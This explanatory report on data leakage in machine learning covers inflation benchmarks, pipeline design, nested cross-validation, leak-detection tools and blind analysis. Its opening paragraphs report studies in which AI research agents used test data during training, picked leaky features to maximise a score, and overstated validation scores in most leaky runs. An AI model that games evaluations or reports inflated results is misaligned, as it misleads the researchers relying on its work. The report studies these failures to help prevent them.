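AI agents that analyse data can make the same mistakes without anyone reviewing each step. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports testing two open-source systems that automate research, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Data leakage was one of four flaws she found, and the systems sometimes accessed test data during training.

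*LeakBench* (2026) tested agents that build clinical risk models, using simulated hospitals and the records of more than two million real admissions. Agents told to maximize a score often chose features that would not be available at the time of prediction. A simple program that searched for whatever raised the score, with no language model, often did the same. This suggests the main cause is the instruction to maximize a score that leakage can raise, and a human analyst with the same goal is under the same pressure.

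In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents had to validate their own forecasting models. Neighbouring time periods in the data were nearly identical, so an agent that held out random periods was testing its model on near-copies of the training data. In 26 of the 28 runs where this happened, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the one it got. The fault was in how the agents split the data, not in preprocessing, but it shows how much the mistake can depend on the model and its instructions. In one part of the experiment, Anthropic's Sonnet model held out random periods in 18 of 35 runs, its Opus model in five and its Fable model in none. When the prompt included an instruction to keep neighbouring periods apart, no claim was more than 0.05 too high.

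### Average inflation in controlled tests

Sharma and Roth both ran correct and leaky versions of each analysis on the same data and compared the AUCs. Sharma made 600 comparisons, covering five mistakes, eight datasets, three kinds of classifier and five random splits. Roth used 2,047 datasets, with a median of 1,901 cases and 18 features, though not every experiment used all of them.

| Mistake | Inflation in AUC, Sharma | Inflation in AUC, Roth |
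|---|---|---|
| Scaling on all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with the median of all the data | −0.001 | – |
| Fitting an outlier filter on all the data | – | 0.000 |
| PCA on all the data | – | 0.001 |
| Scaling, category encoding and PCA combined | – | −0.007 |
| Copies of test cases in the training data | 0.015 | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Feature selection with all the labels | 0.019 | 0.001, or 0.018 with many features per case |
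| Target encoding with all the labels | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Choosing the best of ten models by test score | – | 0.040 |

Where the two studies overlap, both found that label-blind steps made almost no difference on average, while using the held-out labels or copying held-out cases usually raised the score. Sharma's averages are uncertain because they come from only eight datasets. For example, the 95% interval for target encoding runs from 0.006 to 0.049. Roth's outlier result doesn't cover removing outliers separately within each class, which uses the labels.

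The inflation also depends on the classifier. In Sharma's tests, copied cases inflated the AUC of random forests by 0.026 but that of logistic regression by only 0.007, because a forest can memorize individual cases. Leaky feature selection inflated the AUC of random forests by 0.007 and that of logistic regression by about 0.025. Sharma suggests this is because forests are better at ignoring useless features.

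The largest figure in the table, 0.040, is the difference Roth found between the model with the best test score out of ten and one picked at random. Some models are better than others, so part of this difference is a real improvement. On datasets with 100,000 cases, where luck plays little part, the difference was still 0.035.

To estimate the share due to luck on datasets of typical size, Roth trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045, which suggests that luck explains about 90% of the 0.040. But in a second seed experiment, the gain from ten seeds was only 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. On those figures, luck would explain less than half. The 0.040 is best read as an upper limit on the inflation from choosing among ten models this way, or from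 trying ten ways of cleaning the data and keeping the one with the best test score.

### Why a weak signal leaves more room

These averages are much smaller than the inflation in the published failures. The studies of premature birth had inflated their AUCs by 0.36 or more. In the coin-toss example of target encoding, a column with no predictive value and five cases per category had an AUC of 0.75, an inflation of 0.25. When Sharma added a similar column to real datasets, the average inflation was a tenth as large.

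The difference arises because Sharma's other features already predicted the target well. Suppose the classifier's honest scores put the two classes s standard deviations apart, and the leaked column alone would put them l apart. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the best combination of the two gives

separation = √(s² + l²)

and a separation d corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. A leaked column with an AUC of 0.75 has l = 0.95, and its effect depends heavily on how good the classifier was without it:

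| AUC without leakage | AUC with the leaked column | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

Sharma's results roughly follow this pattern. The inflation was 0.098 on a survey about extramarital affairs with a clean AUC of 0.70, almost exactly as the formula predicts. It was 0.044 on a simulated dataset with 150 features and a clean AUC of 0.74, about half the prediction. On a wine dataset with a clean AUC of 0.997, it was practically zero and could not have exceeded 0.003. Half of Sharma's datasets had clean AUCs above 0.98, and the affairs survey and the simulated dataset account for nearly three quarters of the average inflation.

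The formula also explains why several leaks together inflate results less than their separate effects would suggest. Each leak leaves less room for further inflation. When Roth combined four mistakes, the total inflation was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 92% of datasets.

Rosenblatt and colleagues saw the effect of a weak signal most clearly in brain scans. They used connectomes, which record how strongly the activity of each pair of brain regions is linked, to predict three characteristics of young people. Because these are numbers and not classes, the researchers measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They kept the 5% of connections most related to the target, choosing them either within each training set or from all the participants. The table gives the results for one dataset of about 400 to 600 people:

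| Target | Correlation, correct selection | Correlation, leaky selection |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Score on a reasoning test | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The scans contained no detectable information about attention problems, yet with leakage they appeared to predict attention problems better than they actually predicted reasoning. Adding duplicates of 20% of the participants had a similar effect, raising the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.28 for attention problems. This is a serious problem for science because surprising claims often concern signals for which earlier evidence was weak.

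Leakage also changed which connections seemed important. The typical correlation between the leaky models' weights and the correct models' weights ranged from only 0.39 to 0.72 across the datasets and targets. A researcher could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the brain even when leakage barely inflated the prediction score, as with age.

### Features per case and cases per category

Averages from ordinary tables also provide little information about data with far more features than cases. Roth's typical dataset had about one feature for every hundred cases. Leaky feature selection inflated the AUC by 0.001 on average when there were fewer features than cases. Among 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten cases, the inflation averaged 0.018 and reached 0.10 in some datasets with about as many features as cases.

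Biomedical data can have a much higher ratio of features to samples. The leukaemia dataset that Ambroise and McLachlan re-analysed had 99 times as many genes as samples, about a thousand times Roth's threshold for calling a dataset high-dimensional.

The hospital's table is in between, with 1,000 proteins and 200 patients. Suppose all the proteins are noise and the analyst picks the best 20 using every patient's label. By the earlier reasoning for random features, the chosen proteins' gaps between ill and well patients average 0.41 standard deviations, and all 20 together separate the classes by 1.8, which gives an AUC of about 0.90. The inflation over chance is 0.40, more than 20 times Roth's average for high-dimensional data.

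For target encoding, the number of cases per category matters most. Sharma varied this number for logistic regression and found an inflation of 0.059 with about two cases per category, 0.029 with five, 0.012 with ten and 0.006 with fifty. A leaked label therefore matters little when an analyst encodes 50 US states in a table of a million people, but much more when they encode postcodes in a table of 2,000.

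Small samples usually make leakage worse and its effect harder to measure. In Roth's tests, oversampling inflated the AUC by 0.25 with 50 cases and 0.07 with 2,000. Rosenblatt and colleagues tested the effect of having relatives on both sides of the split. This mistake had almost no average effect in the full datasets, but when they predicted reasoning scores using repeated samples of 100 people from their largest dataset, it changed the correlation by anywhere from −0.34 to 0.25. A researcher who fixes a leak in a small study and sees no drop in performance therefore can't conclude that the leak was harmless.

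The studies of premature birth combined few early births, many synthetic cases and almost no true signal. The published failures are also a selected group, because researchers tend to re-analyse results that look too good and so are more likely to find the cases where leakage did the most damage. Inflation in the average affected paper is probably well below that in the famous failures, but in fields with small samples and many features it is probably well above the benchmark averages.

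### When label-blind steps cause bias

Moscovich and Rosset argue that some label-blind steps are unsafe to run on the whole table, despite the near-zero averages. Their clearest example is merging rare categories.

Suppose a model predicts a patient's cholesterol from the clinic alone. Readings are differences from the overall average, scaled so that the clinics' true averages have a variance of 1, and patients within a clinic vary around its average with variance σ². Before running leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst uses the whole table to find every clinic with only one patient and merges these clinics into a group called "other". The model predicts the overall average, which is zero, for patients in that group and the average of the training patients from the same clinic for everyone else.

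The problem arises when exactly one training patient attended the held-out patient's clinic. With two patients in total, the clinic isn't merged, so the model predicts the training patient's reading. The average squared error of that prediction, measured against the clinic's true average, is σ². But when a new patient's clinic has only one patient in the table, the clinic has been merged, so the model predicts zero and the average squared error is 1.

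With n training patients and C equally common clinics, Moscovich and Rosset's expressions for the two errors simplify to

reported error − true error = (n/C) × (1 − 1/C)ⁿ × (σ² − 1)

If patients within a clinic hardly vary, σ² is close to 0 and the reported error is too low. With 40 clinics and 41 patients, the reported error would be 0.36, when the true error is 0.73. If patients vary a lot and σ² is 2, the reported error is too high by 0.36, because the held-out patient's presence prevented merging that would have improved the prediction. The analyst used no labels in either case.

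This bias matters only if many categories have one or two cases. The product of the first two factors is 0.03 with 201 patients in the 40 clinics and 0.0004 with 401 patients.

Moscovich and Rosset found that keeping the features with the highest variance before fitting a linear regression can make the model look worse than it is. If the analyst measures variance on all the cases, she tends to choose features on which the held-out cases happen to have extreme values, which lead to larger errors. In a simplified version with a single chosen feature, the bias disappears as cases are added, but grows without limit as features are added to a fixed number of cases. Scaling the data before the lasso, a regression method that drops weak features, also made the model look slightly worse with five features, but not with 10,000.

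A preprocessing step tends to cause more bias when the held-out cases can change its outcome. In a dataset on superconductors, some chemical measurements vary on a far larger scale than others. When Moscovich and Rosset drew 1,000 random samples of 20 chemicals and kept the ten measurements with the highest variance, they got the same ten in 995 of them. The held-out cases had almost no influence on the choice, so there was almost no bias. After they put the measurements on a common scale, the choice was less stable and the bias appeared.

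Even with a large sample, preprocessing that ignores the labels can make validation scores misleading. Moscovich and Rosset give an extreme example, a step that leaves every case in the table unchanged and replaces any other case with a fixed value. A model can then have a perfect validation score and be useless for every new case, however many cases the table has. Nobody would do this on purpose, but the example rules out a general proof that ignoring the labels is enough to keep validation reliable.

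These findings are consistent with the benchmarks. Roth and Sharma mostly tested tables with many more cases than features, and they measured AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases. Moscovich and Rosset measured squared error, often with very few cases, and they say the effect in real research needs more study. They also cite Hornung and colleagues (2015), who found that running PCA on all the samples overstated the performance of gene-expression classifiers. In Roth's much larger and narrower tables, the same mistake added only 0.001 to the AUC.

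## How can code keep every fitted step away from held-out labels?

Most leaks in coded steps have the same remedy, which is to set the held-out cases aside before fitting anything:

1. Split the cases first, keeping related ones together.
2. Fit every preprocessing step, and then the classifier, on the training part.
3. Apply the fitted steps unchanged to the held-out part, and score the predictions.
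4. In cross-validation, start again from the original data in every fold.

scikit-learn's *common pitfalls*, a chapter of the Python library's user guide, reduces this to one rule for programmers, which is never to call `fit` on test data.

The split needs the most thought. If a patient appears in the table twice, both rows have to go into the same fold, or the classifier can score well by recognizing the patient. Baygin and colleagues advise analysts to decide what will be new when the classifier is used, such as new people, and to hold out whole units of that kind. Suppose a dataset has 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. If the classifier has to work on new people, the dataset has only 30 independent cases. Repeatedly splitting the 600 recordings at random would give a stable estimate of accuracy on people already in the training data, not on new people.

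If the hospital wants to use its classifier at clinics that aren't in its table, the analyst should hold out whole clinics. Every held-out patient then comes from a clinic absent from the training data, so target encoding gives them all the overall average. The score will correctly reflect that the clinic column doesn't help at new clinics.

### One pipeline, written two ways

Suppose the analyst wants to fill in missing cholesterol readings, target-encode the clinic, keep the 20 best columns and train a classifier. In the pseudocode below, X is the table of features and y is the list of labels. This version is wrong:

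```
fill the gaps in X with the medians of X
replace each clinic in X with its share of ill patients, from y
X = the 20 columns of X most related to y
for train, test in 5 folds:
    model = classifier fitted to X[train] and y[train]
    record the AUC of model on X[test] and y[test]
```

The medians do little harm, but the second and third lines use every patient's label. The right version moves everything inside the loop:

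```
for train, test in 5 folds:
    A, B = copy of X[train], copy of X[test]
    m = medians of A
    fill the gaps in A and B with m
    s = share of ill patients in each clinic, from A and y[train]
    encode the clinics in A out of fold, and those in B with s
    c = the 20 columns of A most related to y[train]
    model = classifier fitted to A[c] and y[train]
    record the AUC of model on B[c] and y[test]
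```

The held-out labels, `y[test]`, now appear only in the last line, where the code scores the predictions. An analyst can check her own program by looking for any other line that uses them.

The code also works on copies of X. If it changed X itself, the second round would start with clinic figures that the first round computed using the labels of patients who are now held out.

### Choosing settings with nested cross-validation

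The analyst fixed the number of columns at 20. If she instead tries several numbers and keeps the one with the best cross-validated score, she has used the held-out labels to choose it, and that score will tend to be too high. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites an experiment by Varma and Simon on 40 cases with random labels, where the true error was 50%. When they used the same cross-validation to choose the settings and estimate the error, the estimate was 38% to 42%. Nested cross-validation reduced the bias to 4 percentage points or less.

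Nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation inside another. Suppose the analyst wants to compare 20 settings, made up of four numbers of columns and five values of a parameter that limits the size of the classifier's weights. With five outer and five inner folds, the code does the following:

1. The outer loop holds out 40 of the 200 patients.
2. The inner loop divides the other 160 into five folds of 32 and tries all 20 settings on them. It refits the imputation, encoding and selection on 128 patients each time.
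3. The code takes the setting with the best inner score, refits the whole pipeline on the 160 patients, and scores it on the 40.
4. It repeats this for the other four outer folds and averages the five scores.

The five rounds may produce five different settings, which is no more of a problem than selecting different features in each fold. To build the classifier the hospital will use, the analyst runs the inner loop once more, on all 200 patients.

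The cost in model fits follows from a formula that Baygin and colleagues give:

fits = outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1) = 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505

Building the final classifier takes another 101 fits, for a total of 606. Without the outer loop, the analyst would need only those 101. Nesting raises the total time from 17 minutes to an hour and 41 minutes if each fit takes ten seconds, and from four days to 25 if each takes an hour.

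Nested cross-validation is worthwhile when the analyst uses the data to choose some settings and has too few cases for a separate test set. With many thousands of patients, she could set aside a large test set, tune by ordinary cross-validation on the rest, and use the test set once. If she fixes every setting in advance, she doesn't need the inner loop.

In scikit-learn, `GridSearchCV` runs the inner loop and stores the winning score as `best_score_`. Researchers sometimes report that score as the model's performance, although it was used to select the model. Passing the `GridSearchCV` object to `cross_val_score` adds the outer loop.

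### What pipeline software enforces

These loops are easy to get wrong when written by hand, so most libraries offer a pipeline object that joins the preprocessing steps to the classifier. Calling `fit` on the pipeline fits every step, in order, to the training cases, and `predict` then applies the fitted steps to new cases without refitting them. During fitting, scikit-learn's pipeline calls `fit_transform` on the training cases, which makes the library's target encoder encode each case using labels from other folds.

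scikit-learn demonstrates the benefit with feature selection on random numbers. Moving the selection from before the split into a pipeline brought the accuracy down from 76% to the correct 50%.

In R, the recipes package, part of the tidymodels family of modelling packages, does the same job. Its `prep` function estimates each step, and its `bake` function applies it. But a programmer can still preprocess the whole table before passing it to the pipeline. Roth notes that scikit-learn, tidymodels and mlr3, another R framework, give no warning when this happens.

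The R package fastml refits preprocessing steps in every fold by default. Korkmaz, Goksuluk and Karaismailoglu (2026) call this guarded resampling in *fastml*. The package also stops if a split leaves no held-out cases, and it rejects recipes that seem to depend on outside data. Its developers acknowledge that it can't detect preprocessing done before the table was loaded.

Their demonstration of the danger is less convincing than the design. They simulated ten sites with large offsets between their readings and tested on one site at a time. Standardizing the readings within each site before the split gave an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for guarded resampling. Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage, but most of it probably comes from removing the offsets. The guarded version put all the sites on one common scale, which left the offsets in place. When readings were standardized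 within each site, each site's average came only from its own patients, so the held-out site had no influence on the training data, and no step used the labels. A new site with 100 patients on file could standardize its readings in the same way.

Roth proposes stricter software, also called *ml*, for Python and R. Its `split` function records a fingerprint of each part of the data, and its `fit` function rejects any table without a recorded fingerprint. The programmer can score the test part only once per session. The check in `fit` would block the wrong version of the hospital's pipeline if the analyst passed her preprocessed table straight to `fit`. It wouldn't stop her from adding a column derived from the target before calling `split`, as Roth acknowledges. Nobody has yet tested whether programmers who use the software make fewer mistakes.

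### Steps that delete rows

A preprocessing step in a scikit-learn pipeline can change a patient's features but can't drop the patient, because every held-out patient needs a prediction. Analysts who want to remove outliers or patients with doubtful diagnoses therefore tend to do it on the whole table before running the pipeline.

The recipes package allows steps that delete rows. By default it runs them on the training data and skips them for new data, which is right for deleting doubtful cases. Skipping can go wrong if a later step depends on the skipped one. In an example from the tidymodels documentation, a recipe takes the logarithm of a car's engine size and then subtracts the average. If the programmer marks the logarithm as skippable, the same car gets a value of −0.21 as training data and 155 as new data.

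For one of these steps, which drops rows with missing values, the manual on RDocumentation suggests usually deleting the rows "outside and before" the recipe. This avoids the mismatch, but the pipeline no longer controls the deletion. That is acceptable if the hospital would turn away new patients with the same gaps and the analyst reports how many patients were dropped. It is a mistake if the rule for deleting rows uses the diagnosis, because those deletions should happen inside each fold, on the training rows only. The pipeline in imbalanced-learn, an add-on to scikit-learn, can do this, and it handles oversampling the same way.

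### Tracing data through the code

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to trace how data move from one line to the next. It sorts the functions of common Python libraries by whether they handle each row separately (such as filling gaps with a fixed number), combine information across rows (such as calculating an average or selecting features), or duplicate rows. The paper's tool finds the lines that train and test each model, and warns of preprocessing leakage if the training data depend on a calculation across rows that included the test data.

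In the wrong version of the hospital's pipeline, the column selection combines information from all 200 patients and its result reaches the classifier, so the tool would give a warning. Checking for this by eye is tedious. In the notebooks that Yang and colleagues studied, the leaking calculation was on average 293 lines away from the training step.

They checked 100 randomly chosen notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) for leaks by hand, then ran the tool on them. It could process 94. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 real leaks. The published accuracy is 92.9%, but a tool that never gave a warning would have scored 79%. Accuracy was measured over 282 yes-or-no answers, one for each of three kinds of leak in each notebook, and the correct answer was "no" for 223 of them.

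Yang and colleagues then ran it on 107,603 notebooks from GitHub, a website for sharing code:

| Kind of leak | Share of notebooks with a warning |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing fitted to training and test data together | 12.3% |
| Test cases, or copies of them, in the training data | 6.5% |
| Repeated use of the same test data, with no fresh test set | 18.5% |
| Any of these | 29.6% |

The true shares are probably higher, because the tool misses about a third of leaks. The researchers had found at least one leak in 40 of the 100 notebooks they checked by hand, and preprocessing leakage in 20.

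However, the 12.3% includes notebooks in which preprocessing leaked information without using the labels. The most common sources of leakage were scaling, averages, PCA and word counts, which usually ignore the labels. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, leakage often made little or no difference to the accuracy.

Only 5.5% of the notebooks used pipelines, and the tool found preprocessing leakage in 18.1% of those. That is higher than the overall rate of 12.3%, possibly because people who use pipelines do more preprocessing. In the examples the researchers inspected, programmers had often left some steps outside the pipeline.

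### Newer detectors

Several later tools build on this work. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) adds leak detection to a popular program for writing Python. *LeakageDetector 2.0*, by Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), works on notebooks and offers to fix the leaks, using either fixed rules or a language model. They relied on Yang and colleagues' accuracy figures, and their evaluation used 31 files and three student volunteers. The automatic fixes need checking because, in the published example for preprocessing leakage, the corrected code splits a table that no earlier line creates, so it wouldn't run.

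In *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković aim to prove that a program has no leakage. Their method considers every way the program could run and gives a warning if it can't rule out a leak. According to Roth, when the same researchers tested a 2024 version on 2,111 notebooks, 93% of the warnings were correct. The proof covers only leaks that fit their definition, which concerns whether the training and test data are independent.

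Language models can check code for mistakes that are hard to express as rules. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) prompts a small language model with 66 prepared questions about a program, each describing one kind of mistake. One of these is leaky target encoding, for which Samsonau found no documented check in earlier tools. On Yang and colleagues' hand-labelled notebooks, the tool found every case of preprocessing leakage, but 35% of its warnings about it were false. It found no cases of test data in the training set.

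The tool did worse on code from 38 published papers. Only 5 of its 21 most serious warnings, a category that includes data leakage, were correct according to a stronger language model. It also reads one file at a time, so it can't connect a selection step in one script with a test in another. Still, an analyst checking a single program can tolerate a few false alarms, so catching most problems matters more to her than avoiding incorrect warnings.

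AI agents that write their own analyses can use such checks as they work. *MLE-STAR* (2025), an agent that builds machine learning models, has a language model extract the preprocessing code, look for leakage and rewrite the code if it finds any. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), a language model judges automated research systems from their code, final paper and logs of what they ran. The logs can show test scores that influenced a decision but no longer appear in the code.

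### Label leaks that these checks miss

A program can pass all these checks and still leak the labels:

- **Deleted rows.** Yang and colleagues' tool treats every filter as harmless, because analysts filter so often that warnings would be of little use. It would not object if the hospital's analyst deleted all the doubtful diagnoses before the split.
- **Steps that need the held-out label.** If the analyst fills in missing cholesterol with training averages for each outcome group, no test data reach the training step, so a tool that looks only for that flow gives no warning.
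- **Numbers typed in by hand.** If she finds the best age cut-off by looking at all 200 patients and writes `age > 58` in the code, the 58 looks like any other constant.
- **Data that arrive with the leak inside.** Two of the civil-war studies loaded a table that earlier researchers had already imputed using the outcome. Their own code could have been perfect.
- **Classes prepared in different ways.** Yang and colleagues exclude features that give away the label, and splits that separate related cases, because detecting either requires knowing what the data mean.

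A more reliable safeguard is to keep the held-out labels where the program can't read them. Yang and colleagues recommend that a client who commissions a model keep the test data and do the final evaluation. Prediction contests on the website Kaggle often withhold only the labels and release the test features. In two such contests, about 56% of the notebooks preprocessed the training and test data together, but none of them could use a test label in doing so. Withholding labels also stops an analyst from typing in a cut-off that she found by using them. It can't remove a leak already in the features, such as a decimal point that appears only in the records of ill patients.

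## How can cleaning decisions made by hand be kept blind to the target?

Pipeline software can refit a coded step in every fold, but not a decision that somebody made by looking at the data. Suppose the hospital's analyst finds a cholesterol reading of 52 in her table, when most patients have readings between 3 and 9. She decides that somebody left out a decimal point and changes it to 5.2. The pipeline then loads the corrected table as if it were raw data. She can't make such decisions afresh in every fold, because she would remember the held-out patients.

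Labels can influence manual cleaning decisions if the analyst sees a patient's diagnosis while deciding what to do with a reading, or if she cleans the table in several ways and keeps the version that scores best.

Suppose 20 of the 200 patients have unusually high cholesterol readings, which are unrelated to the disease, and six of the 20 are ill. The analyst keeps all six because a high reading seems natural in an ill patient, but she deletes seven of the other 14 because it looks like a mistake in a well one. Ill patients now make up 6 of 13, or 46%, of those with high readings, although only 30% of all patients fell ill. If she did this before the split, the held-out patients show the same false pattern, so the test appears to confirm it. Her deletions have the same effect as removing outliers separately within each class, but someone checking the code wouldn't find them because she made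 them by hand.

### Keeping the version that scores best

An analyst who never sees the diagnoses can still let them influence her cleaning decisions if she picks the version of the data with the best test score. Suppose she cleans a table in ten ways and tests each version on the same 200 held-out cases, and the classifier's true accuracy is 80% for every version. Each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If the ten scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would look about 4 points better than it is.

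Real versions of one table share most of their rows, so the classifiers make many of the same mistakes. If the scores have a correlation of r, a share r of their variance is luck common to all the versions, which can't help one of them beat the others. This leaves

inflation = c × √(A(1 − A)/n) × √(1 − r)

where A is the true accuracy, n is the number of test cases, and c is the average height of the best draw in standard deviations. With A = 80% and n = 200, the inflation in percentage points is:

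| Versions tried | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 2.9 |

These figures would double with only 50 test cases and fall almost to zero with many thousands. Roth saw the same decline as samples grew. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC by 0.137 on samples of 50 cases and by 0.005 on samples of 10,000.

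Analysts often try more versions than they remember, because they tend to look for mistakes only when a result disappoints them. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, call this habit biased debugging. An analyst who rechecks her cleaning after a score of 74% but not after 82% is choosing by score, even if she never compares a list of versions.

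Honest analysts can make very different choices with the same data. In *Many hands make tight work*, Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not, with estimates ranging from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect. The teams differed in their statistical models as well as their cleaning, so this doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning, but it does show how much choice an analyst has while keeping the analysis reasonable.

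### Six practices

The practices below run roughly from the weakest to the strongest, and analysts can combine them.

| Practice | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Log every change, and report exclusions by class after unblinding | Nothing directly, but readers can see whether one class lost more cases | A few minutes per decision |
| Remove the label column before looking at the data | Decisions that depend on a visible label | Errors that show only against the label stay in for now |
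| Write each decision as a rule about features, and apply it to every case | Exceptions for individual patients | The rule will treat a few cases wrongly |
| Look only at the training cases | Rules shaped by held-out cases | Faults that occur only in held-out cases go unnoticed |
| Have one person hold the labels and another clean | Peeking, whether or not anyone intends it | A second person's time, and some delay |
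| Seal a test set and score it once | A final score inflated by trying many versions | Fewer training cases, and no second attempt |

Cleaning decisions are easier to keep blind to the target when they are written as rules that cover every patient. "Treat any cholesterol reading above 20 as missing" applies to everyone in the table and to every new patient. "Patient 83's cholesterol is wrong" is a judgement about one person, and nobody can tell later whether the diagnosis influenced it. If the analyst needs outside information, such as a clinic's explanation of a strange weight, she can still write a rule for when to call the clinic, and then call about every patient who meets it.

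An analyst who looks only at the training patients can see their diagnoses without inflating the held-out score, provided that her rules for held-out patients use only features. She can't safely do this with cross-validation, because every patient is held out at some point. Hiding the labels is therefore the main protection in a study too small for a separate test set.

### Scoring more than once

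An analyst who scores a model on a sealed test set, changes a cleaning rule and scores it again has begun to fit her decisions to that set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a method called Thresholdout to permit repeated use of held-out data. The analyst submits a classifier to a program, which compares its accuracy on the training and held-out cases. If the two accuracies are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it reports the held-out accuracy with calibrated random noise added.

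Because the analyst learns so little each time, the number of questions she can ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times she overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

They also propose a method that answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the accuracy is at least 80%. After k answers, the analyst could have received at most 2ᵏ different sequences of answers, so she could have gone on to choose at most 2ᵏ different analyses. Suppose each of those analyses, if fixed in advance, would have a 0.1% chance of being badly misleading. After five answers, the chance that the analysis she chooses is badly misleading is at most 32 × 0.1% = 3.2%. After ten, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the risk.

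*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) mentions an algorithm by Blum and Hardt that applies similar reasoning to the leaderboards of prediction contests. These methods suit organizers with large test sets and many entrants. For a hospital with 50 held-out patients, where one patient changes the accuracy by 2 percentage points, scoring once is simpler and probably safer.

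### Blind analysis in physics

Many particle physicists also decide which records to discard without knowing how the result will change. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, show why with an example. Suppose 2,500 background events fall in the region where a new particle would appear, and a physicist applies ten filters that each keep 90% of them. About 872 should remain. If she looks at the result while setting each filter, and each keeps 1% more events there than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 is three standard deviations and looks like a signal.

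Klein and Roodman also suspect that physicists have stopped looking for errors once a result matched expectations. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with each other but were 17 kilometres per second away from the later value. The experiments had used different techniques, and a later review speculated that the researchers had searched for errors only until their results were close to the accepted value. Klein and Roodman can't say conclusively whether such bias has affected measurements in their field, but they recommend blinding anyway because nobody can measure the bias afterwards and subtract it.

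One early precaution was very simple. Frank Dunnington, who published a measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932, needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate the answer. He asked his machinist to make it close to 340 degrees but not exactly, and did not learn the true angle until he had finished everything else. Modern experiments use several methods:

| What physicists hide | Example |
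|---|---|
| The region where a signal would appear | A search for a rare particle decay at Brookhaven, which fixed all its filters before opening the region and found no events |
| The final number | The KTeV experiment, whose software added a secret constant to the result |
| The number of events | The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which added an unknown number of neutrons and removed an unknown 20% to 40% of all events |
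| Most of the data | The gravitational-wave experiment LIGO, which tuned one analysis on 10% of its data and then discarded that part |

The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis. In blind analysis, a computer can show analysts their results with added random noise, a systematic shift or scrambled labels (Stanford News, 2015, introduction to an interview with MacCoun).

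For a classifier, scrambled labels are the most useful of these. If the diagnoses are shuffled among patients, the hospital's analyst can run her entire program, find the bugs and check every feature's distribution, but she can't see which decisions would help. A secret constant would work less well, because if the software added 0.06 to every AUC, she could still tell which version scored best. KTeV dealt with a similar problem by also multiplying its result by a hidden +1 or −1, so that the physicists couldn't tell whether a change had raised or lowered it.

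Klein and Roodman warn that none of their methods works if people accept or reject events one at a time by eye, much as they do when cleaning data by hand. Blinding is easier for the hospital, because a colleague can remove the column of diagnoses, whereas a physicist looking at an event often sees what she is trying to count. But the warning still applies when other columns reveal the diagnosis, and it is a good reason to prefer written rules.

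### Blinding and preregistration

Psychologists more often guard against bias by preregistration, publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data. MacCoun and Perlmutter, quoted by Christensen, object that nobody can anticipate every decision or programming bug, so researchers end up making some choices after seeing their effect on the results. Blinded analysts can respond to surprises in the data without knowing how their choices affect the results.

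Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, tested the two methods on 120 teams that used the same survey to study whether religious people report higher well-being. They randomly assigned 61 teams to preregister and 59 to write their analysis on blinded data, in which the well-being scores had been shuffled among people in the same country. The shuffling kept each person's well-being answers together, so teams could still check the quality of the questionnaire.

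After receiving the real data, 24 of the preregistering teams departed from their plan, compared with 10 of the blinded teams. The biggest difference was in the rules for excluding people, which 10 preregistering teams but only one blinded team changed. The results were 71 times as likely if blinding reduces departures as if it makes no difference (a Bayes factor of 71).

Blinded teams had already seen the data's oddities when they settled their plans, so they had less reason to change those plans later. The experiment shows that blinding produces plans that need fewer changes, which is valuable, but the experiment didn't measure whether the final results were less biased.

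The researchers had also expected blinding to save time, but found strong evidence that it did not. The blinded teams reported an average of 33 hours of work, compared with 24 for the other teams, although the hours varied too much to show that blinding takes longer.

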